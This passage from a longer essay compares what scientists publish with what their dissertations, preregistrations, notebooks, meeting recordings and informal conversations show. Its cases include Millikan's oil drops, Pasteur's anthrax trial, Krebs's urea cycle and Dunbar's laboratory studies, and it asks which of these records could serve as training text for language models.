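Doctoral dissertations provide another earlier version of published studies, since students usually have to report everything they tested. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues traced dissertations in management research to the journal articles that came from them. The share of hypotheses that were supported rose from 45 per cent in the dissertations to 66 per cent in the articles. Authors had dropped hypotheses that failed, added ones that succeeded, reversed the direction of some predictions and in some cases altered the data.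 Referees may have asked for some of these changes, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Preregistration was meant to prevent this. A preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses and methods that researchers file before they see the data. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 459 preregistrations in psychology with the published papers and found that about half of the studies left out a preregistered hypothesis and more than half added a new one. In nearly a fifth, the direction of a prediction had changed. They did not find good evidence that the added or altered hypotheses had statistically significant results more often than the rest. Some researchers may have found a clearer way to state their question or run out of space.

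As with the FDA's files, the missing material exists as text. A questionnaire, dissertation or preregistration, paired with its article, records how researchers turned a plan into a paper. A model trained on these pairs could learn some of what researchers change when they write up a study. It would still have to infer their reasons, because neither document normally gives them.

### Attempts that no registry counts

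A study enters any of these lists only when someone has a plan firm enough to submit. By then a TESS applicant has settled on a question, and a company has spent years selecting a drug. The lists leave out whatever applicants and companies tried and rejected before that. They also leave out repairs and false starts after approval, unless these end the study.

Lishner (2021), who proposed a typology of unpublished studies in psychology, notes that the extent of the file drawer depends on which population of studies one has in mind. A registry of planned studies might list two entries for Marta, her heat experiment and the summer student's follow-up, and record that one remained unpublished. The eleven sugar trials would not appear, because they weren't separate studies and she had no reason to announce each one.

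The closest thing to a count of abandoned work comes from the trials that Speich and colleagues followed. Researchers stopped 31 per cent of them early, most often because they could not recruit enough patients, and 39 per cent of the trials that stopped for lack of patients had no public results. These were all large, formal projects. Nobody has measured how many smaller attempts precede a typical published experiment. That number surely varies greatly between a survey, which a researcher runs once, and software or a cell culture, which can fail several times in a day.

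These small failures may matter more than null studies for learning how to do research. A null study reports what happened after the researcher had decided what to measure and how. A record of a failed attempt could show what went wrong, what the researcher suspected, what they changed next, and when they gave up. Tracking planned studies to publication cannot recover these details, even if the list of studies is complete.

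### Which failures are worth writing up

There is a reasonable case for leaving most failures unreported. Howitt and Wilson defend leaving false starts out of papers because readers have no use for them, and this argument is stronger when the false start led nowhere. Failed experiments are also often ambiguous. If Marta's sugar has no effect on frozen yeast, the sugar may be useless, or she may have used too little or thawed the tubes too fast. Finding out which would take more work than the result seems to justify.

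Lee accepts much of this and sorts failures into three types. Some result from a faulty method, some are sound experiments with a negative outcome, and in the rest it is unclear which of the two happened. Lee considers sound negative results almost always informative, but thinks a faulty method deserves a report only if others are likely to make the same mistake. Lee also warns that a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports.

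Lee's main argument is that leaving failed experiments in the file drawer made sense as long as finding a record of someone else's failure took more effort than repeating the experiment. A language model can search and compare far more text than a person can read, so a report that no human would have found may now save somebody months of work. Lee adds that training models requires new human-written text and that records of failure would correct the models' bias towards success. Models that chemists trained on failed reactions provide some early support for the second point.

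A rough calculation with invented figures shows when reporting a failed project saves more time than it takes. Suppose repeating the project would waste 500 hours, and there is a 10 per cent chance that another group will try it. If that group has a 5 per cent chance of finding a report of the first failure, writing one saves 2.5 hours on average. If a language model raises the chance of finding it to 90 per cent, the average saving is 45 hours. A structured note that takes five hours to write would then be worthwhile, but a full paper that takes 100 hours still wouldn't.

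Easier searching therefore strengthens the case for short, standardised records much more than the case for journals of negative results. It doesn't give researchers any more reason to write up their null results. The TESS researchers who abandoned theirs did so because they didn't expect to get them published or had something better to do, and writing them up would have saved time for other people rather than for themselves. Lee concedes that a system for publishing failures is useless if no one contributes to it, and that the paper offers no solution to the problem of incentives.

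Many unpublished failures were never written up, which is a further difficulty for the argument about training data, since Lee describes them as the largest untapped source of human-written text. In TESS, researchers never wrote up 31 of the 48 null results, even though they had won a competition to run the experiments and already had the data.

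## Scientists' notebooks compared with their published accounts

Laboratory notebooks sometimes record the small failed attempts that no registry lists. A scientist fills in a notebook day by day, before knowing which experiments will matter. A historian who compares it with the resulting paper can therefore learn what the scientist tried, in what order, and how much the paper leaves out.

Comparing a notebook with the published paper is slow. The historian looks for the notebook page behind each published table, follows the arithmetic from the raw readings to the printed figure, and checks for later corrections, which may be in a different ink. Pages that match nothing in the paper are often the most interesting because they show what the scientist chose to leave out, though the reasons are harder to recover.

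### Millikan's oil drops

The best-known case is the American physicist Robert Millikan's measurement of the charge on the electron, which helped win him a Nobel Prize in 1923. Millikan sprayed tiny drops of oil between two metal plates. He timed a single drop as it fell under gravity, then switched on an electric field and timed it as it rose. Now and then the drop picked up a charged molecule from the air, which changed how fast it rose.

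If electric charge comes in indivisible units, the drop always carries a whole number of them, n, and each change also involves a whole number, n′. Let t be the time of the fall, and let T and T′ be the times of the rise before and after a change. Two quantities should then be equal, because both are proportional to the unit of charge:

- from the total charge: (1/n)(1/t + 1/T)
- from the change in charge: (1/n′)(1/T′ − 1/T)

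In *The scientific imagination* (1998, first published in 1978), Holton compared Millikan's major 1913 paper with two notebooks covering October 1911 to April 1912. On one page from March 1912, for the run published as drop 41, two quantities agree to about 0.1 per cent, and Millikan wrote "Beauty" in the corner. Thirteen minutes later he started on another drop, for which the quantities differed by about 1 per cent. He noted that the error was high and that he would not use it. He also considered omitting the next drop, but crossed out his note and published it as drop 39.

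Holton counted about 140 runs in Millikan's notebooks. The paper reports 58 drops, yet Millikan wrote in italics that they were "not a selected group" but all the drops he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. He repeated the claim in a later book and added that he had omitted none.

### The dispute over the missing drops

Discordant runs mattered to Millikan because Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, was reporting "subelectrons", charges well below Millikan's unit. Holton explains how Ehrenhaft could have used the drop that Millikan rejected in March as evidence for them. One of the sums on that page is 0.09723. Millikan assumed that it represented 14 units of charge, or 0.006945 per unit, but the changes in charge gave 0.006992. Dividing by 13.9 instead gives 0.006995, which almost matches, but would mean that charge can come in tenths of Millikan's unit. When Millikan attributed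 the mismatch to error, he was relying on the hypothesis he wanted to test.

Holton doesn't condemn Millikan for this. He argues that new work needs a "suspension of disbelief", in which a researcher puts off judging results that seem to refute a promising hypothesis. Apparatus often fails, and Millikan's notes mention falling battery voltage, air currents and stopwatch errors. Ehrenhaft seems to have kept every reading. He published one set of 1,000 measurements with peaks at charges that have no simple whole-number relation to each other. Students who repeat Millikan's experiment today also get widely scattered results.

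Later readers of the notebooks disagreed about which runs to count. In 1981, Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian, found 175 drops in them. Many came from the months before the first published drop, when Millikan was still getting the apparatus to work. Franklin recalculated the results and concluded that the exclusions hardly affected the value of the charge, although they made it look somewhat more precise. He thought some of the exclusions were cosmetic.

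David Goodstein, a physicist at Caltech, defended Millikan more fully. He counted about 100 drops in the weeks the paper covers and set aside about 25 that Millikan had abandoned partway. Of the remaining 75 or so, Millikan published 58. Goodstein also pointed out that the claim about an unselected group comes in a passage on a correction for air resistance, not in the argument that charge comes in units. Millikan had written a little earlier in the paper that the 58 were the drops with complete series of observations.

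Holton counted 59 per cent of Millikan's runs as left out, and Goodstein about 23 per cent. Even by Goodstein's count, about 17 complete runs are missing, so Millikan's sentence was untrue as he wrote it. His conclusion was still right. William Fairbank and Franklin reanalysed the published and unpublished drops in 1982 and found no convincing evidence of fractional charges. Millikan's value for the charge was about 0.6 per cent too low, but *August, 1913*, a short history from the American Physical Society, attributes this to a wrong figure for the viscosity of air.

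Millikan disclosed some of his selection of drops. Wilcox (2016), in *Robert A. Millikan meets the credibility revolution*, points out that the 1913 paper states a preference for drops that took between 10 and 40 seconds to fall. Faster drops were hard to time, and collisions with air molecules disturbed the slower ones. Wilcox, an economist, finds this preference reasonable but notes that nobody knows how Millikan chose the two limits.

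Millikan had been more open three years earlier. In his first major paper he graded his observations with stars. In a second paper, also from 1910, he reported leaving out three drops whose values were 2 to 4 per cent too low, and guessed that each was two drops stuck together. In the meantime Ehrenhaft had recalculated the first paper's data drop by drop and used the scatter in the results to argue against him. Holton remarks that Millikan learned not to publish such grades. If he is right, Millikan stopped publishing his judgements partly because an opponent could exploit them.

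A text predictor trained on the 1913 paper would learn from 58 drops, all with good results. The notebooks are more useful for learning to do research because they contain a long series of readings, many with an experienced physicist's verdict. But the verdicts are brief. "Something wrong" appears several times, often with no indication of what was wrong.

### Pasteur's unpublished results

Louis Pasteur, the French chemist who developed vaccines against anthrax and rabies, asked his family never to show his notebooks to outsiders. The notebooks, which record thousands of experiments day by day, eventually reached the national library in Paris, according to Times Higher Education's *The legend of Pasteur turns sour* (1995). The Princeton historian Gerald Geison compared them with Pasteur's publications in *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur* (1995) and accused Pasteur of deception and unethical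 conduct. Max Perutz, a molecular biologist and Nobel laureate, replied to Geison in The New York Review of Books in December 1995.

The clearest charge concerns a public trial of the anthrax vaccine in 1881. Pasteur had published on a vaccine made by weakening the bacteria in air, and sceptical veterinarians challenged him to demonstrate it. His team vaccinated 24 sheep, left another 24 unvaccinated, and then injected all of them with anthrax. Two days later, all the unvaccinated sheep were dead and all the vaccinated ones were alive, although one vaccinated ewe died the next day. Pasteur did not disclose that the trial used a different vaccine, which his collaborators had weakened with potassium bichromate. Geison found this in the notebooks.

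Perutz accepted that finding but defended Pasteur, arguing that he never publicly claimed to have used the air-treated vaccine, that air and bichromate both work by oxidation, and that the air-treated vaccine later worked on farms. By 1894 more than three million sheep had received it, and about 1 per cent of vaccinated sheep died of anthrax, compared with 9 per cent of unvaccinated sheep. Geison replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books (1996) that Perutz was treating practical success as an excuse for a misleading account.

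Perutz's figures show that the air-treated vaccine worked, but not that it was the one used in the trial. Anyone who knew Pasteur's earlier publications would naturally have assumed it was, and only the notebooks show that Pasteur used a different one.

The dispute over Pasteur's experiments resembles the one over Millikan's. Pasteur argued that microorganisms never arise from lifeless matter, and that a boiled liquid stays sterile if no germs get in. Geison observed that Pasteur disregarded some of his own flasks that failed to stay sterile. Pasteur also dismissed a rival, Félix-Archimède Pouchet, who had found growth in boiled hay infusions. Perutz considered dismissing these results common sense, because Pasteur had strong evidence and could expect that someone would eventually find the source of the error. It took 14 years to discover that the hay contained spores that survive boiling.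 Pasteur was therefore right to keep his conclusion, although he had wrongly blamed Pouchet's results on sloppy work.

Geison and Perutz also disagreed about Pasteur's rabies treatment. In July 1885 Pasteur arranged the treatment of Joseph Meister, a nine-year-old boy whom a rabid dog had bitten 14 times. The injections began with the weakest material and grew stronger. In his first experiments on dogs, Pasteur had used the opposite order, with variable results. He had begun testing this weakest-first order on dogs only 40 days before he used it on Meister. None of those dogs had developed rabies, and 27 days had passed since their final injection. Geison called the decision to treat Meister reckless, while Perutz thought it would have been heartless to refuse.

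The two men largely agree on the dates and results of the experiments, which the notebooks record, but they disagree about how much evidence was enough, and that question cannot be answered from the notebooks.

### Krebs and the urea cycle

Most of the argument over Millikan and Pasteur concerns honesty, but the historian of science Frederic Lawrence Holmes used notebooks mainly to study how an investigation develops from day to day. According to *In search of that Eureka moment*, a Times Higher Education review of his last book, he thought detailed daily narratives could weaken the illusion that scientists proceed logically towards an inevitable conclusion.

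His best-known reconstruction follows Hans Krebs, a German biochemist who began studying in 1931 how the liver makes urea, the compound the body uses to get rid of surplus nitrogen. Krebs and a medical student, Kurt Henseleit, kept thin slices of liver alive in flasks, added ammonia and other substances, and measured how fast urea formed. For months they tried one substance after another with little result. In November they tested ornithine, an amino acid, together with ammonia, and urea production rose sharply.

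Krebs did not immediately infer a cycle from this result. He first tested related compounds and found that they did not have the same effect. Further experiments showed that, with a small amount of ornithine, the liver could make much more urea than the nitrogen in the ornithine could account for. Ornithine was therefore acting as a catalyst, which takes part in a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Biochemists already knew that the liver splits another amino acid, arginine, into urea and ornithine. By the spring of 1932 Krebs had combined these facts into a cycle. Ornithine takes up ammonia and carbon dioxide and turns into arginine by way of a third amino acid, citrulline. The arginine then splits into urea and ornithine, and the ornithine can react again.

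According to Holmes, ornithine was one of many substances that Krebs tried, and Krebs needed months to work out what its effect meant. Textbooks make ornithine look like the obvious place to start. The notebooks record Krebs's decisions in order, including the ones that led nowhere, but Holmes still had to ask him about his reasons more than 40 years later.

### KEKADA, a program built on the reconstruction

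If Holmes had recovered the process in enough detail, a computer should be able to follow it. Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon tried this with a program, KEKADA. In *The processes of scientific discovery* (1988), they say the work was possible only because Holmes's detailed study existed. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes the experimental discovery of the urea cycle as the first to be simulated in detail.

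KEKADA repeatedly applies rules to choose a problem, propose an experiment and set an expectation for the outcome. When a result falls outside the expected range, the program treats it as a surprise and makes explaining it the new goal. Other rules then suggest next steps, such as changing the concentration of a substance or testing chemically similar ones. Given the surprising result for ornithine, the program proposes a sequence of experiments much like Krebs's and eventually arrives at the urea cycle.

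This is good evidence that the reconstruction is coherent and that a fairly simple strategy could have produced the discovery, but much weaker evidence that notebooks alone contain enough to learn from. Kulkarni and Simon took the program's rules from an account of the same discovery it then reproduced, and that account relied on interviews as well as notebooks. They also gave the program its knowledge of chemistry, and it could not run experiments on liver slices, so the results had to come from outside.

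Kulkarni and Simon even decided by hand what an experiment consists of. In their scheme, ornithine is an "independent entity", its concentration is a variable that might matter, and the goal is to determine which factors are relevant to a phenomenon. The acidity of the solution and the tissue-slice method are "apparatus variables", which support the experiment but do not directly cause the result.

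This division was correct for Krebs's experiments. In Marta's, the incubator temperature caused her yeast's surprising survival, but it would probably have been classed as an apparatus variable. A program with that division built in might detect that the survival was surprising but would be unlikely to trace it to the incubator. Deciding which features could matter is a large part of research, and people had already done this for KEKADA.

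### Faraday's numbered diary

The laboratory diary of Michael Faraday, the English physicist and chemist, contains more of that earlier stage. Faraday kept it for about 40 years. From 1832 he numbered its paragraphs consecutively, ending above 16,000. The numbers let him refer back to earlier work and let historians trace how he returned to an observation years later. The whole diary has been in print since the 1930s, so it is far easier to study than most notebooks.

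Friedrich Steinle, a historian of science, used Faraday's work on electricity and magnetism to describe what he calls exploratory experimentation. In a new field, a researcher may have no theory to test or even a settled vocabulary. Faraday moved wires and magnets into many positions, changing one condition at a time to see which affected the outcome. Rules and concepts came out of this work. Medawar held that every experimenter starts with an expectation, but in exploratory work the expectation could be as vague as a hunch that position matters.

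David Gooding studied how Faraday discovered in 1821 that a wire carrying a current can be made to circle a magnet. Gooding drew diagrams that separate what Faraday did with his hands from what he thought, and repeated the experiments himself because he could not understand them from the diary entries and sketches alone. Ryan Tweney, a psychologist, did similar work on Faraday's 1850s research into how thin films of gold affect light. Hundreds of Faraday's glass slides survive, with numbers that match entries in the diary. A reader may not be able to tell what an entry describes without seeing the slide, and the same would be true of a model trained only on the printed text.

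Faraday's work also shows that a published paper can closely match the notebook when the author wants it to. Around 1850 he looked for a connection between gravity and electricity, found none, and published the negative results.

### Lavoisier's drafts

Even a complete notebook can miss reasoning that takes place after the experiments. Holmes found this when he studied Antoine Lavoisier, the French chemist whose work in the 1770s and 1780s explained burning and breathing in terms of oxygen. Several of Lavoisier's memoirs survive in successive drafts, and Holmes saw from them that Lavoisier worked out some of his conclusions while writing. While explaining a result, he would notice a difficulty, cross out a passage and arrive at a different interpretation, sometimes one that called for new experiments.

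Writing the paper was therefore part of the research. This complicates Medawar's complaint that a finished paper disguises the order in which things happened, because an author who arranges an argument for readers can discover a gap in it. If Marta first thought of heat as a protection against freezing while drafting her introduction, the idea would be missing from her notebook, and only an early draft would show where it came from.

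Drafts like these are text, so a model could learn from them how a claim changes when its author looks for weaknesses. But authors had little reason to keep them once the paper was published, and anyone who now revises a single computer file overwrites each version with the next unless the software saves a history.

### Which notebooks survive

Historians can compare notebooks with published accounts for very few projects. Caltech's facsimile of Millikan's *Oil Drop Experiment Notebooks* covers the only two notebooks he preserved. Those from 1909, when he was developing the method, are missing. None of Ehrenhaft's notebooks survive, so nobody can check how he treated readings in private. Many older notebooks exist only as handwritten pages in archives, and scans of them are of limited use to a model that predicts text until someone transcribes the figures, sketches and crossings-out. Some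 scientists now keep open notebooks online, but these cannot replace the older ones.

The notebooks that historians choose are also unusual. Lavoisier and Krebs are among the six scientists in Holmes's last book, and all six made celebrated discoveries. Archives keep the papers of famous people, and few readers would want a day-by-day account of a project that failed. This creates the same problem as a literature that reports only successes. Millikan and Pasteur both set aside results that contradicted their views, and both were right. To estimate how often setting aside such results is a good idea, historians would also need the notebooks of forgotten scientists who did the same and were wrong.

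Notebooks also record actions more fully than reasons. Scientists write them for themselves to read a few weeks later, when they will need the voltage and the temperature more than an explanation of why the experiment seemed worth doing. Letters and interviews can fill in some of the missing reasons. Holmes could question Krebs, but Krebs answered from memory about choices he had made as a young man.

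## Recordings of reasoning in laboratory meetings

In the early 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar tried to capture scientists' reasoning as it happened, instead of asking them about it decades later, by taping the weekly meetings of working laboratories and analysing the talk sentence by sentence. He called this the "in vivo" method, after biologists' term for work on living organisms. He used "in vitro", their term for work in glassware, to refer to ordinary psychology experiments.

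### A year in four laboratories

*How scientists think* describes a year Dunbar spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. For the first four months he stayed in the laboratories during the day, read grant proposals and drafts, and looked for when new ideas appeared. The weekly meeting was one of the main occasions. At these meetings, a member presents recent results and the others question them, suggest experiments and dispute the interpretation.

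Dunbar therefore built the study around the meetings. Before each meeting, he asked the presenter what the data meant and what the next step would be. He then recorded the meeting and interviewed the presenter again to see what had changed. By the end of the year he had followed 19 projects. He had picked projects that were just starting, so the tapes include failures as well as successes. Of four projects in the largest laboratory, two led to discoveries, one failed and one made little progress.

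People with a background in molecular biology transcribed the tapes, and coders classified each statement by the kind of reasoning it contained. This is slow work, and the main published counts cover no more than 16 meetings each. *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning In Scientific Laboratories* (Dunbar, 1997) reports on a larger collection of more than 50 hours of tape, from a programme that had grown to eight laboratories at two universities.

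### Surprising results

Psychology experiments had suggested that people tend to overlook evidence against their own hypotheses. Baker tested this on four meetings of an immunology laboratory in *How Scientists Reason* (1994), a thesis supervised by Dunbar. The presenters discussed results from 70 experimental conditions. They had expected 22 of the results, were surprised by 18, and had made no prediction about the other 30. Members gave most of their attention to the surprises, with 176 exchanges about them compared with 23 about the expected results. Ten of the surprises contradicted the presenter's hypothesis, and eight of those led someone to propose a new one.

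*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 12 meetings of three molecular biology laboratories, in which scientists discussed 417 results from 165 experiments. More than half of the results, 223, went against the scientists' predictions. The scientists usually blamed the method at first, for example a wrong incubation temperature. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results with further experiments, and 84 of those results recurred. Once a result had recurred, the scientists were more willing to change their theory.

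| Explanation offered | First occurrence (223 results) | After the surprise recurred (84 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with the method | 196 (88%) | 33 (39%) |
| Existing or revised theory | 27 (12%) | 51 (61%) |

In interviews, the scientists said they were cautious at first because experiments often go wrong. The figures partly support this, since 70 of the 154 surprises they followed up did not recur. In an experiment by Fugelsang and colleagues, 32 students similarly gave too little weight to data that conflicted with a theory they had been told, but gave the data more weight as they accumulated.

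The notebooks of Millikan and Pasteur could not show how often scientists are right to set aside an unwelcome result. These counts come closer because they include all kinds of surprises, whether or not they led to anything, but they do not show which explanations were correct. If a surprise does not recur, the first result may have been an error, or the scientists may have changed something important when they repeated the experiment.

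In the immunology laboratory, Dunbar saw little attempt to explain surprises away, but scientists in the later study blamed the method for nearly nine in ten. The three laboratories in the later study worked on bacteria, parasites and viruses, so the kind of research may explain the difference. Timing may also matter. Dunbar found that scientists ignored early surprises that conflicted only with an assumption they had made to get an experiment working. They paid attention if a surprise conflicted with a central assumption of the field or came late in the project.

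### Reasoning shared among several people

Dunbar calls it distributed reasoning when several members of a group contribute to the same argument. At one meeting of an HIV laboratory, a postdoctoral researcher drew 11 general conclusions from five sets of findings. His colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of these conclusions. In that laboratory, 30 per cent of all inferences combined premises from different people, and 12 per cent involved more than two people.

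Dunbar also taped a discovery as it happened. He disguised the diseases to protect the laboratory. One type of immune cell was known to cause a heart disease, and another a joint disease. Biologists assumed that each type was attracted to a single organ and started the disease when it arrived. A postdoctoral researcher reported that he had found both types in both organs and could not explain why.

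The head of the laboratory asked what the two types shared that could let them enter the heart. The researcher thought of a colleague's experiments and inferred that both types carried the same chemical modification. The head and other members added further steps until they had replaced the single mechanism with two, one for entering an organ and another for starting the disease. Someone compared this with a related human disease, and the group adjusted the new model to fit.

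A paper on this work would present the two mechanisms and the evidence for them. It would not need to mention that the head's question had enabled the group to explain a puzzling result.

### Analogies in meetings and in lectures

Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 laboratory meetings, and only two came from outside biology. One compared a chance result to a monkey typing Shakespeare. Scientists used both to explain a point to colleagues, and neither produced a hypothesis. Popular accounts of discovery, by contrast, often feature an analogy with something remote, such as the solar system for the atom.

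Scientists made 40 analogies within the same organism and 57 to a different organism. They used analogies to a different organism more often when forming hypotheses, for example by guessing that a gene in the malaria parasite does the same job as a similar gene in clams. They found 31 of these analogies by searching a database for genes with similar sequences. For analogies within the same organism, they mostly recalled particular experiments, and in 22 cases the experiment came from their own laboratory.

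In *Analogies Out of the Blue*, Saner and Schunn (1999) looked at whether scientists use analogies differently once their work is finished. They compared five meetings of two psychology research groups with three formal lectures in the same department. About a fifth of the analogies in each setting were remote, meaning that they linked psychology with another domain. Lecturers used 71 per cent of their remote analogies to support an argument, whereas people in the group meetings mentioned remote analogies but never reasoned with them.

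The percentages imply about seven remote analogies in each setting, with five of the seven used in the lectures and none of the seven in the meetings. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lecturers were different people describing different projects. Saner and Schunn recommend following the same projects from meeting to lecture. If their interpretation is right, a model trained on lectures and memoirs would learn to attribute discoveries to the analogies that best explain them to an audience.

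### What the participants forgot

In interviews after the meetings, scientists rarely remembered the analogies they had used. After a week, a month, three months and nine months, Dunbar asked the researcher with the misplaced immune cells how the discovery had come about. The man never mentioned the analogies from the meeting, or that other people had supplied part of the reasoning. Dunbar adds in his 1997 paper that scientists had forgotten key parts of their reasoning only two days after a meeting, and were very surprised when they saw the transcripts.

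A scientist who has forgotten a step does not know that anything is missing. The omissions in earlier cases were different, because Millikan knew about the drops he left out, and Marta could have written down her colleague's remark about overheated cultures. Medawar wanted authors to admit where their hypotheses came from, but an author who tries to do so a month later may sincerely give a wrong answer.

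Notebooks may not capture much of this reasoning either. Saner and Schunn consider them a good source when scientists keep them properly, but Dunbar thinks scientists never record many of the key steps in them. He compares analogies to scaffolding, which people take down once the new idea no longer needs it.

The evidence on forgetting is weaker than that on surprises. Dunbar does not say what share of steps people forgot, and he follows only one researcher's case in detail. However, he reports the same result from his psychology experiments, where people could not describe how they had reached a solution even immediately afterwards.

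### Recordings of other kinds

Dunbar had earlier studied discovery under controlled conditions with the psychologist David Klahr. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), they taught 20 adults to program a toy robot tank and then asked them to work out what an unexplained function did. Some participants searched their memory for a hypothesis, while others ran experiments until they could generalise from the results. Klahr and Dunbar described discovery as a search through two spaces, one of possible hypotheses and one of possible experiments, with findings in each guiding the search in the other.

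All but one of the adults succeeded. Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave the same task to 22 children aged 8 to 11. Only two found the rule, although 14 were certain they had. The experimenters could log every attempt and compare every hypothesis with the right answer, so the task yields a complete research trajectory, meaning the ordered sequence of decisions, including those later abandoned. But the robot always worked as designed, so participants never had to decide whether a surprising result came from a faulty method.

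Susan Trickett, Christian Schunn and colleagues recorded a stage of research that comes before the laboratory meeting. They taped scientists, including astronomers, examining their own new data on a screen. The astronomers noticed features that did not fit and kept returning to them, much as Dunbar's biologists did with unexpected results.

Nancy Nersessian, a cognitive scientist who had previously worked from historical records, spent years observing bioengineering laboratories. In *Why/How to Study Scientific Thinking*, she argues that observation combined with interviews allows a fuller analysis of how thinking fits into scientific practice than historical records do. The engineers she observed did much of their thinking by building models, so a recording of their conversations would contain only part of it. One group grew nerve cells in a dish and built a computer simulation of the dish,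 and ideas from the simulation changed how the group understood the living cells.

### How far to trust what people say

Psychologists had doubted people's accounts of their own thinking long before Dunbar. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and offer a plausible explanation instead. They cited an earlier experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one cord like a pendulum. Many people found it only after the experimenter had casually set a cord moving, but most did not mention this hint when asked how they had solved the problem. One participant, a psychology professor, instead described an image of monkeys swinging through trees.

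Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that the reliability of a verbal report depends on how the researcher obtains it. If people simply say what they are thinking during a task, the report is usually accurate and speaking does little except slow them down. Reports become unreliable when people have to explain their reasons or recall their thoughts after a delay. Steps that have become automatic through practice do not appear in either kind of report.

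Dunbar's recordings of laboratory meetings capture talk as it happens, and he did not have to ask anyone to speak because the talk would have taken place anyway. But he analyses it with methods designed for people thinking aloud, and a presenter at a meeting is addressing colleagues and an employer. The presenter has prepared what to say and may be defending a conclusion reached privately days before. The recordings are therefore good evidence of how a group argues but weaker evidence of how any one member thinks.

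There are also few recordings of laboratory meetings. Christensen, a psychologist who recommends the same method for studying designers, warns that the labour involved leads to small samples. Dunbar chose his laboratories because they were outstanding, so his results may not apply to ordinary ones. He had no comparison group, so his results cannot show which habits made these laboratories successful.

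### Transcripts as training text

Meeting transcripts would give a text predictor information that papers lack. Transcripts of a series of meetings show a surprise, the first explanation, the repeat experiment and the revised explanation in the order they occurred, as well as colleagues correcting a conclusion before publication. *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science* analyses the design of a single experiment at an immunology meeting, and finds that scientists still have many steps and decisions to work through even when the theory is fully specified. A transcript can include this work, while a methods section gives only the final design.

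A program could find some of the analogies in the transcripts by searching a gene database, as the biologists did. The 22 analogies with a laboratory's own earlier experiments are harder to find elsewhere, particularly if those experiments were never published. Transcripts also omit the images that presenters point at while they talk, and a remark such as "this band is too faint" means little without the picture.

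The amount of text is small. Saner and Schunn's eight sessions produced almost 95,000 words, or roughly 9,000 an hour. At that rate, Dunbar's 50 hours would come to about 450,000 words, the length of around 100 scientific papers. Speech recognition has made transcription cheap, so a laboratory could now keep such a record with little effort.

At least one collection of recorded research meetings is public. The International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley recorded about 72 hours of audio from 75 meetings between 2000 and 2002, and released it with transcripts for research on speech recognition. Most were regular meetings of the institute's own research teams, so they contain real discussion of work in progress, though only in computing and related subjects. It is unclear whether any biology laboratory has released a comparable set.

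Confidentiality is a larger obstacle than cost. The laboratories Dunbar studied gave him complete access, but he still had to change the names of diseases and describe the mechanisms vaguely in his account of one meeting. Publishing the paper removes the risk that a competitor will use the results, but other passages may still be awkward. For example, the meeting about the immune cells ended with a researcher explaining why a rival laboratory had missed the discovery.

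## Knowledge exchanged in conversation

Researchers also talk to people outside their own laboratory, at conferences, on visits and over the telephone. In the early 1960s Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed that the leading researchers in a specialty form an "invisible college", an informal network whose members share results and judgements before publishing them, or without publishing them at all. If Price was right, some of what these members know is missing from the specialty's papers, so neither a newcomer who reads every paper nor a text predictor trained on them would learn it from that reading or training alone.

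### Finding the colleges

Price invited several researchers, including the sociologist Diana Crane, to a small conference in his office at Yale to encourage work on the idea. Crane (1989) recalls in *How Scientists Communicate* that the early studies examined whether scientists in a specialty had any personal contact or simply read each other's work. Her main study used questionnaires and publication data on 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*.

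Crane reported in 1969 that scientists named contacts who had never published in their research area as often as contacts who had. A map of the area based on its publications would therefore have missed half of these ties. A few highly productive scientists held the network together, and a tie to one of them connected a less productive colleague to most of the network.

Crane later called her general model of these networks highly speculative, because it described change over time but her data came from a single point. The early studies were also much more about how scientists communicated than about what they told each other. They are good evidence that invisible colleges exist, but they do not measure how much knowledge passes through them.

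### How early news travels

William Garvey and Belver Griffith worked on a large American Psychological Association project that tracked when and where psychologists reported their research findings. *Communication and information processing within scientific disciplines* (Garvey and Griffith, 1972) describes a long series of such reports. Typically, a psychologist told close colleagues first, then spoke at local seminars and a national convention, and sent out copies of the manuscript. By the time the journal article appeared, the people most active on the topic usually knew the result.

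Between 1962 and 1976, the amount of research that psychologists published in core journals or presented at their association's conventions doubled, yet *A comparison of two major scientific information exchange processes in psychology* found that they had come to rely more on informal communication.

Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* describes a more recent survey, which suggests that early sharing is still normal. About 67 per cent of physical scientists and 75 per cent of mathematicians, biologists and social scientists disclosed results before final publication. Conference talks and preprints count towards these figures, so some of this sharing leaves a public text. But only about 6 per cent of researchers disclosed ideas before they were sure the results were valid.

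Early news of research spreads unevenly. *Who presents and where?* (2020), a study of seminars in American economics departments, finds that scholars with the most promising ideas are more willing to present new projects at top departments.

Engineers depend even more on talk. In the 1960s and 1970s Thomas Allen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed pairs of teams working separately on the same problem, and asked where their ideas came from. The engineers got few ideas from the literature and many more from customers, suppliers and colleagues. Allen also found that a few people in each laboratory, whom he called gatekeepers, read widely and knew outsiders. Their colleagues learned about developments elsewhere by asking them.

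People can ask a gatekeeper only about something they know they need. Menzel had earlier interviewed biochemists, chemists and zoologists at an American university about how they exchanged information, including what reached them by chance (*Planned and Unplanned Scientific Communication*). Marta learned about overheated cultures by chance, when her colleague mentioned them in the corridor.

### Mathematics in person and on paper

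The topologist William Thurston (1994) argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematics loses a great deal when it is written down, even though it should lose less than any other subject because a proof needs no apparatus. He estimated that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, while the same proof takes an hour as a talk and fills 15 or 20 pages as a paper, which a specialist needs hours or days to understand. In person, people draw, gesture and make sound effects, and the listener can steer the speaker to the difficult part. Writing a paper means translating the ideas into symbols, which readers then have to translate back.

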